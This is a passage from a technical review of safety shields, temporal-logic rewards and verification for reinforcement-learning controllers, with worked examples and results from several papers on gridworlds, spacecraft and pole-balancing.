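As with exact probabilities, the program restarts the calculation each time it removes an action. If every action in a state reaches the threshold, the program keeps the safest one and records that it can't guarantee the rule from that state.

Reed and Lahijanian's bound on the running time contains the factorial of the number of actions, a 41-digit number for 35 actions. But each restart follows the removal of at least one action from at least one state, so the number of restarts can't exceed the number of state-action pairs.

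They also prove that the guarantee carries over from the cells to the real system. The theorem as stated assumes that the controller takes the same action everywhere in a cell, but a neural network may not do this. The reasoning still applies to such a network because the worst case for each cell already includes every action the shield allows there.

### The two-dimensional agent and the satellite

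Reed and Lahijanian tested three two-dimensional environments with p = 0.05: an empty square, a square with obstacles, and the wet area with its drying rule. They ran simulations from a million random starts, each for 1,000 steps. The shielded agents never broke a rule, and the wet-area agent could still do its task.

| Environment | Time to build the interval model | Time to compute the shield |
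|---|---|---|
| Empty square | 967 s | 0.3 s |
| Obstacles | 967 s | 0.3 s |
| Wet area with drying rule | 971 s | 0.8 s |
| Satellite | 17 hours | 273 s |

The timed rule added only a few seconds. Most of the time went into working out where each cell can lead, which doesn't depend on the formula.

The absence of violations is a weak test of the 0.05 limit. Recurring risks add up under an "always" rule, so a state can pass only if the agent can end up somewhere with no worst-case risk. Such places are easy to find here because the noise is at most 0.01 in a square four units wide.

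The satellite was a harder case, with 35 actions: pointing at the sun, sending data to Earth, slowing its reaction wheels and 32 imaging modes. Reed and Lahijanian took 125,000 samples for each action from Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator, and described the state by six numbers, including battery power and wheel speed. They divided the state space into 51,450 cells, or about six per dimension. Halving the cell width in every dimension would raise the total to 3.3 million.

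The rule was to remain safe for the next two one-minute steps (the printed formula covers only one). The shield could guarantee this from 59.6% of the cells. In another 20.4%, no action was good enough, and the rest were presumably unsafe already. Reed and Lahijanian then simulated 1,000 satellites for ten orbits, with random choices in place of a trained controller. All the shielded satellites stayed safe, while all the unshielded ones failed well before the end, typically because they lost power. When Reed and Lahijanian changed the rule to "remain safe for all time", the algorithm found no safe action.

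### Why a short limit is easier to guarantee

Reed and Lahijanian suspect that the six numbers omit something important. For example, the model includes the wheels' speed but not their direction, so it can't be used to predict whether an action will speed them up or slow them down. Suppose an action changes the speed by up to 0.1, the current speed is 0.9 and the limit is 1.2. In the worst case, the speed is still a safe 1.1 after two steps but exceeds the limit after four. The model is equally imprecise in both calculations, but the errors have time to accumulate only under the unbounded rule.

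The method succeeded on the wet-area rule, which is also unbounded, so an "always" does not by itself make the method fail. It does require a model accurate enough to show that the agent can stay safe indefinitely, which is far easier to achieve in two dimensions than in six.

The satellite's guarantee is weak, like any guarantee with a moving horizon. Ten orbits take roughly 900 minutes, or 450 pairs of steps, and a probability of 0.95 for each pair would alone allow almost certain failure over that time. The evidence that the satellites survive longer comes from simulation, where 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about one run in 330.

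*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measured the effect of looking further ahead. In one of its environments, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. The shield tries to keep the risk within its look-ahead below 0.05:

| Steps of look-ahead | Episodes that end in a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.6 |
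| 25 | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 |

The interval formula also has a weakness when rules have no time limit. In the one-dimensional example, every distant cell had an upper limit of 0.01, including unsafe cells. In the worst case, the agent therefore enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.01 at every step. The probability that it has entered one is about 2% after two steps and 63% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% in the long run. With any fixed δ above zero, no "always" rule can pass. An error bound that holds with certainty solves this problem. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) derives such bounds for noise of limited size.

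The two-dimensional shields presumably rely on a bound that holds with certainty, or on a δ so small that the algorithm stops before the risk accumulates. The algorithm starts from a risk of zero and stops when an update changes no value by more than a set tolerance. If the risk per step is one in a million and the tolerance is one in 100,000, it stops after the first update and reports a risk of one in a million, although in the worst case a violation is certain.

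### Counting samples instead

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this mistake by accepting a risk estimate β only if, for the safest action in each state, β is at least the worst-case average of β over the next states. An estimate that meets this condition is never below the true worst-case risk. With a risk of η per step, the condition becomes β ≥ η + (1 − η)β, which only β = 1 satisfies.

They work with finitely many states and estimate the probability of each transition separately. A program tries every action in every state many times and counts how often each next state follows. It uses these counts to compute *Clopper–Pearson intervals*, which are standard confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield from a fixed data set without further trials, and uses Hoeffding's inequality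 instead because it is simpler.

The choice of confidence interval can determine whether a shield exists. In the slippery wet-area world from the previous section, suppose the action "dry" has led to the charger in 30 of 1,000 tries. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 0.020 to 0.043, and the Hoeffding interval from 0 to 0.073. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield can allow "dry" only if it uses the Clopper–Pearson interval.

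All the intervals have to be right at once, so the program divides the permitted chance of error among them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an overall confidence of 0.95. Their gridworld has 225 states and five actions, which makes 253,125 possible transitions, so each interval is allowed about a 2 in 10 million chance of being wrong. This widens the intervals less than it might seem. For a transition that never occurred in 1,000 tries, dividing the error raises the upper limit on its probability from 0.0037 to 0.016.

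A transition that has never occurred may still be possible, so the engineers must either know which transitions exist or supply a minimum probability for those that do. If that minimum is 0.01 and an action has always led to the same state, it takes about 1,600 tries in this gridworld to rule out any other outcome.

The shield uses violation budgets, computed for the worst-case probabilities in the intervals. Its safety guarantee therefore holds in the real environment, both during and after training, if the intervals contain the true probabilities.

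A further theorem bounds the reward lost by using the shield instead of the best safe policy. The bound depends on the error in β, the width of the intervals, and the margin by which the safest policy beats the threshold. It shrinks to zero as the data improve and β becomes exact, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 0.02, probabilities known to within 0.0001 and exact risk values, the bound is still about 17% of the full range of possible returns. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in the limit, but experiments are needed to show how well it performs with realistic amounts of data.

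Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested three environments in two variants each:

| Environment | Rule | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, random danger level | Keep the level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Gridworld | Never enter a bomb cell | 0.5 |
| Gridworld, timed rule | After a bomb cell, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay one more step | 0.99 |
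| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Pacman, slippery | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 |

The timed rule is □(bomb → ◇≤10 (medic ∧ ○medic)), and its automaton has 22 states. Twenty of them cover the ten timer values, each with or without a first step at the medic, and the other two are "nothing pending" and "violated". The product with the gridworld has 4,950 states.

With 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action, the interval-based shields met the required probability wherever the program could build them. For slippery Pacman, the smallest samples produced intervals too wide to build any shield. As the number of samples increased, rewards approached those obtained with a shield built from the true probabilities.

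Shields based on point estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as exact, often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required probability with small and moderate samples. This happens because an outcome that never appears in the sample gets an estimated risk of zero. In the slippery world, for example, the agent has a 74% chance of never slipping to the charger in ten tries of "dry".

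The tests are too small to confirm the stricter thresholds. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of about 6%, so the 0.99 assurance for the timed rule comes from the theorem.

### Is the set of allowed policies maximal?

The earlier slippery world example is a counterexample to Reed and Lahijanian's claim that their algorithm keeps the maximal set of safe policies. It also applies to interval models, because exact probabilities are intervals of zero width. At best, the algorithm finds one of several maximal sets.

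With a time limit of four steps instead of three, it doesn't even do that. When the agent leaves the water, it has four forbidden steps ahead. Waiting slips to the charger with probability 0.02 and drying with probability 0.03, as before. The algorithm finds a risk of 0.0684 for waiting with four steps left and also with three steps left, and it removes both actions in the same round. Once waiting with three steps left is removed, waiting with four steps left becomes safe again, because the agent must then dry off and the total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494, but the algorithm never restores the action. The proof wrongly assumes that an action is of no further use once its risk reaches the threshold.

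Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, instead search for the shield that allows the most state–action pairs. The four-step case has eight such pairs, each a choice to wait or dry off. Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm keeps six, and this search would keep seven. The search requires solving a large optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, which Huynh and colleagues did for models with hundreds of thousands of states. Counting pairs treats all choices as equally valuable, and several shields can tie. In the three-step case, blocking either the first or the second "wait" leaves five of the six choices.

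Heck and colleagues call a shield *saturated* if it is safe and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that such shields always exist. There are generally many, and none of them allows everything that another does.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe Reed and Lahijanian's shield as sound but overly conservative. The four-step case supports both judgements, since everything the shield allows is safe but it blocks more than it needs to. The near-optimality result of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues concerns reward, not sets of actions.

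The largest safe set in an interval model may also exclude most of what is safe in the real system if the intervals are wide. In one of Huynh and colleagues' examples, a robot must reach its goal with probability 0.65 and can move fast or at medium speed. The shield allows only the fast option when the probabilities are uncertain by 0.1, but allows both when they are uncertain by 0.05.

### What the guarantees leave out

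The two methods depend on different assumptions:

| Possible problem | Reed and Lahijanian | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Not covered | Not covered |
| States grouped too coarsely | Still safe, but the shield may find no safe action | Not covered if grouped states behave differently |
| Unexpected noise | Covered up to the assumed maximum | Covered if it was present, with the same probabilities, during sampling |
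| Misleading data | Included in the transition probabilities through δ | Stated separately, as the confidence level |

**Labels.** If the map puts the edge of the water in the wrong place, the shield enforces the drying rule for the wrong area, and no amount of data about the agent's movement will reveal the error. Where edges are uncertain, the designer can err on the safe side for the drying rule by drawing the water, the charger and the obstacles slightly too large and the drying area slightly too small. The agent must also know its position well enough to identify its cell.

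Reed and Lahijanian's intervals cover every point in a cell of the state space, so large cells make the shield stricter without making it unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' method allows states to be merged only if they have the same labels, the same available actions and the same probabilities of reaching each merged group. Leaving the coins out of the Pacman state meets this condition and reduces the model to 4,624 states. Dividing a continuous space into cells would usually break the condition, because points in the same cell behave slightly differently.

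If noise exceeds its assumed maximum, as in an unusually strong gust, it can carry the agent into a cell that the intervals treat as out of reach. Gradual changes such as wear have a similar effect because the data no longer describe the machine as it is. When the data come from a simulator, as in both papers' experiments, the guarantee applies to the simulated system and extends to the real one only as far as the simulator is accurate.

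**Confidence.** With a confidence of 0.95 and a required probability of 0.99, the chance of a violation before anyone has collected the data can be up to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Most of this risk comes from the unlucky 5% of data sets, for which the shield may be unsafe every time the agent uses it. The engineers can't tell from the intervals whether their data set is one of these. The error bound is either right or wrong about a given place for as long as the shield is in use, but Reed and Lahijanian's δ combines the two risks in a single number, as if the bound had a new chance of failing at each step.

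A shield learned during training also can't distinguish an action shown to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried, so a restrictive shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it. The adaptive method in the gravity-well tests therefore bypasses the shield in 5% of steps and takes a random action. This helped in some environments, but the guarantee doesn't cover training as a result.

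### Timed rules in later work

Later data-driven work has mostly tested rules without time limits. The adaptive and fixed-data shields both take a list of unsafe states, so using them with a timed rule first requires building the product of the environment and the rule's automaton. This product has more states but no new physical transitions to learn, so the same samples can be used for every timer value.

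Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, also build interval models of continuous systems, but replace the kernel assumption with a limit on how much the next state can change when the current state changes slightly. Engineers may find this limit easier to justify from physics. *DARSY* (2026) introduces a software tool for this kind of work and reports that no general-purpose one existed before. It names co-safe LTL as a typical specification language. Co-safe LTL can express "reach the goal without breaking the drying rule on the way", but not the drying rule for an endless run.

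Yüksel and colleagues enforce timed tasks, such as periodic visits to moving charging stations, while the agent learns. They use control barrier functions, which restrict the agent's commands so that it stays within a safe set of states, and they assume limits on the disturbances and commands. They also prove a limit on the delay when the agent can't meet a deadline exactly.

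## Training a controller on the formula, and testing a trained one against it

A shield restricts a controller from outside. Engineers can also use the formula to train the controller to break the rule less often on its own, and to check the controller after training.

### The automaton as an input and a source of penalties

During training, a program runs the violation automaton alongside the environment and passes the automaton's state to the network as an extra input, as it can for a shielded learner. The wet-area agent can then learn to avoid the charger at timer 2 and use it at timer 0. The reward can also depend on the timer, for example with a penalty of 1 when the automaton enters "violated".

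Like a run-time monitor, this program can store the timer as a single number, so long waits are much less of a problem than they are for a shield.

Reed and colleagues tested this design in 2024 on a simulated spacecraft that photographs targets on Earth. Every three minutes, the controller chooses between charging, slowing the reaction wheels and two imaging modes. The battery must never fall below 20%, and the wheels must never exceed 80% of their maximum speed. One automaton tracks both the task and this rule, and the reward depends on how it moves:

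- Completing the task earns a reward, and the automaton restarts so that the spacecraft can earn it again.
- Any other change of automaton state earns a reward for progress.
- Reaching a state from which the formula can no longer hold costs 1 and ends the episode.

On a task that required five images in alternating modes, the progress reward reduced spacecraft failures to 1.4% of runs, from 38.9% under an earlier design that rewarded only completion.

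To measure the effect of the safety rule, Reed and colleagues trained controllers with and without it and simulated each one 1,000 times, with no shield:

| Task | Trained on | Completed the task | Broke the rule | Spacecraft failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | task only | 99.6% | 27.1% | 3.4% |
| One image | task and rule | 99.0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Five images | task only | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
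| Five images | task and rule | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

Training on the rule prevented most violations and reduced task performance very little, but the last controller still broke the rule more than twice as often as the study's 5% limit allowed.

Adding a shield after training brought violations below 1% for both five-image controllers. In successful runs, the shield stepped in about 4 times for the controller trained on the rule and 13 to 14 times for the other. With the shield, the controller trained on the rule also completed its task more often, in 85% to 86% of runs compared with 79% to 82%. When the shield was on during training, the controllers came to rely on it. It replaced about half of their actions even in successful runs, and completion fell to between 62% and 75%. Training on the rule without a shield and then adding one for use worked best. This requires a simulator, because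 the learner breaks the rule many times during training.

The spacecraft's rule has no time limit. With a timed rule, an agent could collect the progress reward without doing anything useful. In the wet-area automaton, for example, the timer changes when the agent enters the water and again at each dry step that follows, so an agent that steps in and out of the water would be rewarded every time. For a timed rule, the designer should reward only changes in the part of the automaton that tracks the task.

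### Grading the rule instead of passing or failing it

A reward that depends only on whether a formula is true gives the learner little guidance along the way. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) lets each proposition take any value from 0 to 1. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value so far, and "eventually" takes the highest. The paper's *reward monitor* stores these values and gives the learner a reward at every step.

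For a cart that balances a pole, *balanced* is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at a tilt of about 12 degrees. The value of □balanced then reflects the worst tilt so far. This gives the agent early warning, but after one large tilt the score stays low for the rest of the episode, however well the agent recovers.

When the agent breaks a safety formula, the monitor fixes all later rewards, including those for other goals, at zero or a negative constant, so later success can't make up for the violation. A poorly chosen constant can encourage violations. For example, if the agent loses 1 point on each ordinary step and the constant is zero, it can stop losing points by breaking the formula.

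Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and with hand-written rewards in twelve standard environments. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training. The graded monitors did better than the true-or-false ones in eleven environments. The difference was largest in a task where a two-part arm has to swing upwards, at 94.8% with the graded monitor and 4.8% with the true-or-false one. The hand-written rewards did better than the graded monitors in nine of the twelve. In a gridworld designed to test safety, where the agent has to cross an island without entering the water, the agent reached 96.8% with the hand-written reward and about 76% with either monitor. Adalat and Belardinelli leave operators such as "within t steps" to future work.

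### Rewards for a rule with a deadline

Bozkurt and colleagues did train agents on a timed rule. In their tests, an agent must move some part of a machine, such as a robot's hand, to a position above 3 and later to one below −3, and never leave the range from −6 to 6. After every visit to either end, it must return to the middle within 30 steps:

□((left ∨ right) → ◇≤30 middle)

Each step at either end starts a new deadline with its own clock. The program keeps a list of up to 50 clock values, passes it to the network as input, and calculates the reward from how many obligations are in good order. A program like this is called a *reward machine*.

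For comparison, other networks received the last 5, 50 or 500 observations, or had a built-in memory that they learned to use. Their reward was a running score of how well the formula held. All agents trained for 400,000 steps in each of five simulated environments. Without the deadline, the comparison networks were competitive in one environment. With the deadline, they did much worse, while the agents with the reward machine satisfied the whole formula in all or nearly all test runs. The two groups differed in both memory and reward, so the tests don't show how much each contributed.

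This rule doesn't require a list of clocks. The tests count the deadline in steps, so the earlier deadline automaton, which tracks only the oldest unanswered request, would need 32 states. The list is useful for more complicated formulas and for real-valued times.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that an agent with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But the agent earns nothing while a deadline is open, and every visit to either end leaves a deadline open for at least one step. So no agent that does this task can reach a return of 1, and the theorem does not cover agents that come close.

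An agent can earn a high return while regularly violating the formula. At each trigger, the program gives half of the remaining weight to the new deadline. The first deadline gets 1/2, the second 1/4 and the fifth 1/32, so missing only the fifth reduces the agent's later reward by about 3%. The paper reports satisfaction rates separately, and these are better evidence than the return.

### Adding the rule to a sequence model

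Some controllers learn from a fixed set of recorded runs instead of by trial and error. The Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer treat a run as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and predict the next item much as a language model predicts the next word. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a temporal rule to this training:

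1. The model generates complete runs. At each step, it produces a set of probabilities close to a definite choice, so that small changes to the network still have a measurable effect.
2. A version of the rule's automaton written as matrices processes these probabilities and returns the probability that the run satisfies the rule.
3. The program averages the results and takes the negative logarithm, which is large when satisfaction is unlikely.
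4. It adds this *logic loss*, with weight α, to the usual prediction error, with weight 1 − α.

The tests used a gridworld with bombs and goals. One rule was □¬bomb, and the other added ◇goal. The table compares ordinary training (α = 0) with the best of seven other weights:

| Model and rule | α | Satisfied the rule | Hit a bomb | Reached a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, either rule | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
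| Decision Transformer, either rule | 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, no bombs | 0 | 35.3% | 64.7% | 1.8% |
| Trajectory Transformer, no bombs | 0.8 | 49.9% | 47.0% | 2.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer, no bombs and a goal | 0 | 1.8% | 64.7% | 1.8% |
| Trajectory Transformer, no bombs and a goal | 0.1 | 4.7% | 65.0% | 4.7% |

The Decision Transformer went from complete failure to complete success, but only at the highest weight. Weights up to 0.4 changed nothing, and at 0.6 the agent avoided the bombs but never reached a goal. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less, and Ansarifard and colleagues don't know why. Each setting had only three training runs. Choosing the best weight after seeing the results also makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on a new problem.

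The method accepts any formula that compiles to a finite automaton, so it should also work with the drying rule. Because it is a safety rule, the drying rule needs the *weak* "next" operator, which is true at the last step of a finite trace, where no further step exists. The *strong* next is false there, so using it would make every run that ends during a wait count as a violation, even if the agent never went near the charger.

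### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

In all these methods, a gain elsewhere can outweigh the loss from breaking the rule, as it did in the six-cell grid. It can also lead the agent to choose a larger risk over a smaller one. In the slippery wet-area world, drying off at once fails with probability 0.03 and waiting for three steps fails with probability 0.0588. If waiting earns 0.1 more reward, an agent that maximises its total will wait unless the penalty for a violation exceeds 0.1 / 0.0288, or about 3.5. The probability of a violation therefore depends on both the penalty and the other rewards available to the agent.

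Even with a suitable penalty for breaking the rule, training may not find the best policy. The spacecraft controller lost a point and all later rewards when it broke the rule, and it still broke it in 11.7% of runs. The network also has to act in states it rarely or never met in training, and past penalties may have had little effect on how it acts there.

Discounting weakens penalties far in the future. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a violation 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one, although the two are equally bad under the formula. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews attempts to make rewards match LTL formulas exactly. Researchers found counterexamples to a 2014 translation, and a 2019 design corrected the problem. But even the corrected rewards agree with the formula only as their settings approach a limit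 that no real training run can reach.

### Which rules an agent can learn from samples

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, worked out for which formulas a learning algorithm can offer a guarantee without a model of the environment. They require the algorithm to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. This standard is a form of *PAC* (probably approximately correct) *learning*.

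They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard in every environment if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H positions of every trace determine whether the formula holds.

- □≤k ¬hazard is finitary, with H = k+1, because it concerns only steps 0 to k.
- □¬hazard is not. After any number of safe positions, the next one may still be a hazard.
- The drying rule, □(w → (¬c W≤3 d)), is not finitary either, despite its time limit. After any number of empty sets, the trace may continue with {w}, {c}.
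- The drying rule for a mission of N steps, □≤N (w → (¬c W≤3 d)), is finitary, with H = N+4.

The proof uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent has two actions, one leading to a permanently safe place and the other to a hazard. Each works with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Under □¬hazard, an agent that only takes the right action always keeps the rule, and one that only takes the wrong action eventually breaks it with probability 1. But until the agent first leaves its starting place, it cannot tell which environment it is in.

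For δ = 0.05, an algorithm needs at least 230 samples if p is 0.01, about 2,300 if p is 0.001, and about 23,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every case. When Yang and colleagues tried existing algorithms on such environments, the algorithms needed more samples as p fell.

A ten-step rule, □≤10 ¬hazard, removes the problem because the very rare events that made the unbounded rule hard to learn matter little within ten steps. The wrong action leads to a violation with probability at most 10p, so for ε = 0.05 either action is good enough if p is 0.005 or less. If p is larger, about 460 samples are enough to find the right action with probability 0.95.

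Agents may still learn unbounded rules, but the theorem shows that no fixed number of samples can guarantee it in every environment. Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. If the engineers know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, for instance, p can't be arbitrarily small. Knowing how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour also helps. The shields learned from data depend on similar knowledge, such as a list of possible transitions or a maximum size for disturbances. Alternatively, an algorithm can report the best ε it has reached, but this may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

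### Keeping a bounded rule during training

*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) uses prior knowledge to provide a guarantee for a time-limited task from the first training episode. It assumes that the engineers know which transitions are possible and which have a probability of at least 1 − ε. From this knowledge, a program computes a fixed policy aimed at completing the task and a lower limit on that policy's chance of success.

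Before each episode, the program chooses at random between this fixed policy and a learner trained only to maximize reward. Suppose the task must succeed with probability 0.8, and the fixed policy has succeeded in all of its first 100 episodes. At 99% confidence, its true success rate is at least about 0.938. The program can therefore use the fixed policy in 85% of episodes (0.8 / 0.938) and the learner in the other 15%.

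In simulations, a robot on an 8 × 8 grid had to collect an item, deliver it and return to base, with 20 steps for each part. Its success rate stayed close to the required rate. An earlier method succeeded more often than required and earned less reward.

The guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty. The program also recalculates the lower limit after every episode, so the limit is more likely to be wrong at least once than in any single calculation. The method is a poor fit for rules about serious hazards, because in 15% of episodes nothing stops the learner from breaking the rule. It is better suited to rules about deliveries, where an occasional miss is easier to accept.

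### Checking a trained network over k steps

After training, a program can search for a run in which the network breaks the rule. It creates variables for the state at steps 0 to k and links each state to the next by equations for the network's action and the environment's response. This is called *unrolling*. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the equations and violate the formula. If none exist, the rule holds up to step k for every permitted starting state and every response the environment model allows.

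The agent violates the drying rule over steps 0 to 10 if it is in the water at some step i, at the charger at some step j, where i ≤ j ≤ i+3, and never in the drying area from step i to step j. The solver has to rule out a violation for each of the 38 possible pairs of i and j.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this to networks that carry a memory from one step to the next, treating the memory as another set of variables. The method covers networks built from linear pieces, such as units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit adds a yes-or-no variable at each step, so 64 units over ten steps can add 640.

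To reduce that number, the program first estimates the range of each unit. If the input to a unit can't be negative, the unit needs no yes-or-no variable. The estimates are fast but can be too wide to prove the rule by themselves. In one example, a memory value z starts at 0 and changes by y₁ − y₂ at each step, but never falls below 0. The estimate treats y₁ and y₂ separately. Since y₁ can be as high as 1 and y₂ as low as 0, the estimated maximum of z rises by 1 per step and reaches 3 after three steps. The exact search shows that z always stays at 0, because y₁ is never larger than y₂.

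Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem is decidable for bounded formulas, so a program can always settle it given enough time. For unbounded formulas, it is undecidable in general. A program can still prove some "always" rules by finding an *invariant*, a set of states that the agent can never leave and that includes every starting state but no state that violates the rule.

The program searched for invariants for three networks that balance a pole on a cart. For a network with two layers of 16 units, it proved in at most 12 seconds that the pole stays within each of four tilt limits forever. For a network with a single layer of 16 units, it found violations of all four limits in under 3 seconds. For a third network, with 32 units, it proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but ran past the 10,000-second time limit on two looser ones, even though these follow directly from the strictest.

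For bounded rules, they asked whether a simulated Moon lander stays within a given tilt at a single chosen step. These are the times for the strictest tilt limit:

| Step | RNSVerify, an earlier tool | Earlier exact method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 s | 12.5 s | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 77.7 s | 50.4 s |
| 8 | out of time | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | out of time | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The paper reports that its method is about ten times faster than the earlier exact method at larger steps, but at step 10 it is 3.5 to 4 times faster for the three tilt limits tested. A bounded "always" covers every step up to its limit, so □≤10 would take about 18 minutes if the program checked each step separately. In another test with several agents and nested time limits, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

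The paper's bounded "always" starts at step 1, so it leaves out the starting state, and one of the paper's two printed expansions of bounded until has its operands reversed. The proofs are about a piecewise-linear approximation of each environment. They apply to the original simulator only if the approximation error is small enough or the model accounts for it.

### Testing by running the controller

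The simplest check is to run the controller and feed the labels to the automaton. This works for any controller, including one driven by a language model. Suppose a model has to keep SAFEMIND's two-step limit between switching on the stove and pouring the oil, and plans to switch on the stove, fetch the oil, open the bottle and pour. The automaton rejects this plan before the robot moves, because the pouring comes three steps after the switch. The plan would meet the limit if the robot fetched and opened the oil before switching on the stove. But the robot may fail to open the bottle and have to try again, so the actual run needs checking as well. A language model may also produce a different plan for the same instruction, so one good plan is weak evidence about the next.

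When the automaton reaches "violated", the verdict is final, and the recorded run shows how the violation happened. Runs without a violation provide only statistical evidence. The table gives the number of independent runs needed to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the controller keeps a rule with the required probability:

| Required probability | Runs needed if none breaks the rule | Runs needed if one breaks it |
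|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The testers have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until the result looks good, the actual confidence is lower than stated. The test runs must also resemble real use in their starting states, disturbances and length. Length matters because recurring risks add up under an "always" rule.

For a waiting rule, the number of waits matters more than the number of runs. If 1,000 runs contain only 40 visits to the water and no violations, the violation rate per visit could still be as high as 7%.

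When a run ends in the middle of a wait, the automaton has found no violation, but the agent might have gone to the charger one step later. Testers can count such waits separately as undecided, or continue each run until the timer reaches 0. Otherwise, very short runs would make almost any controller look safe.
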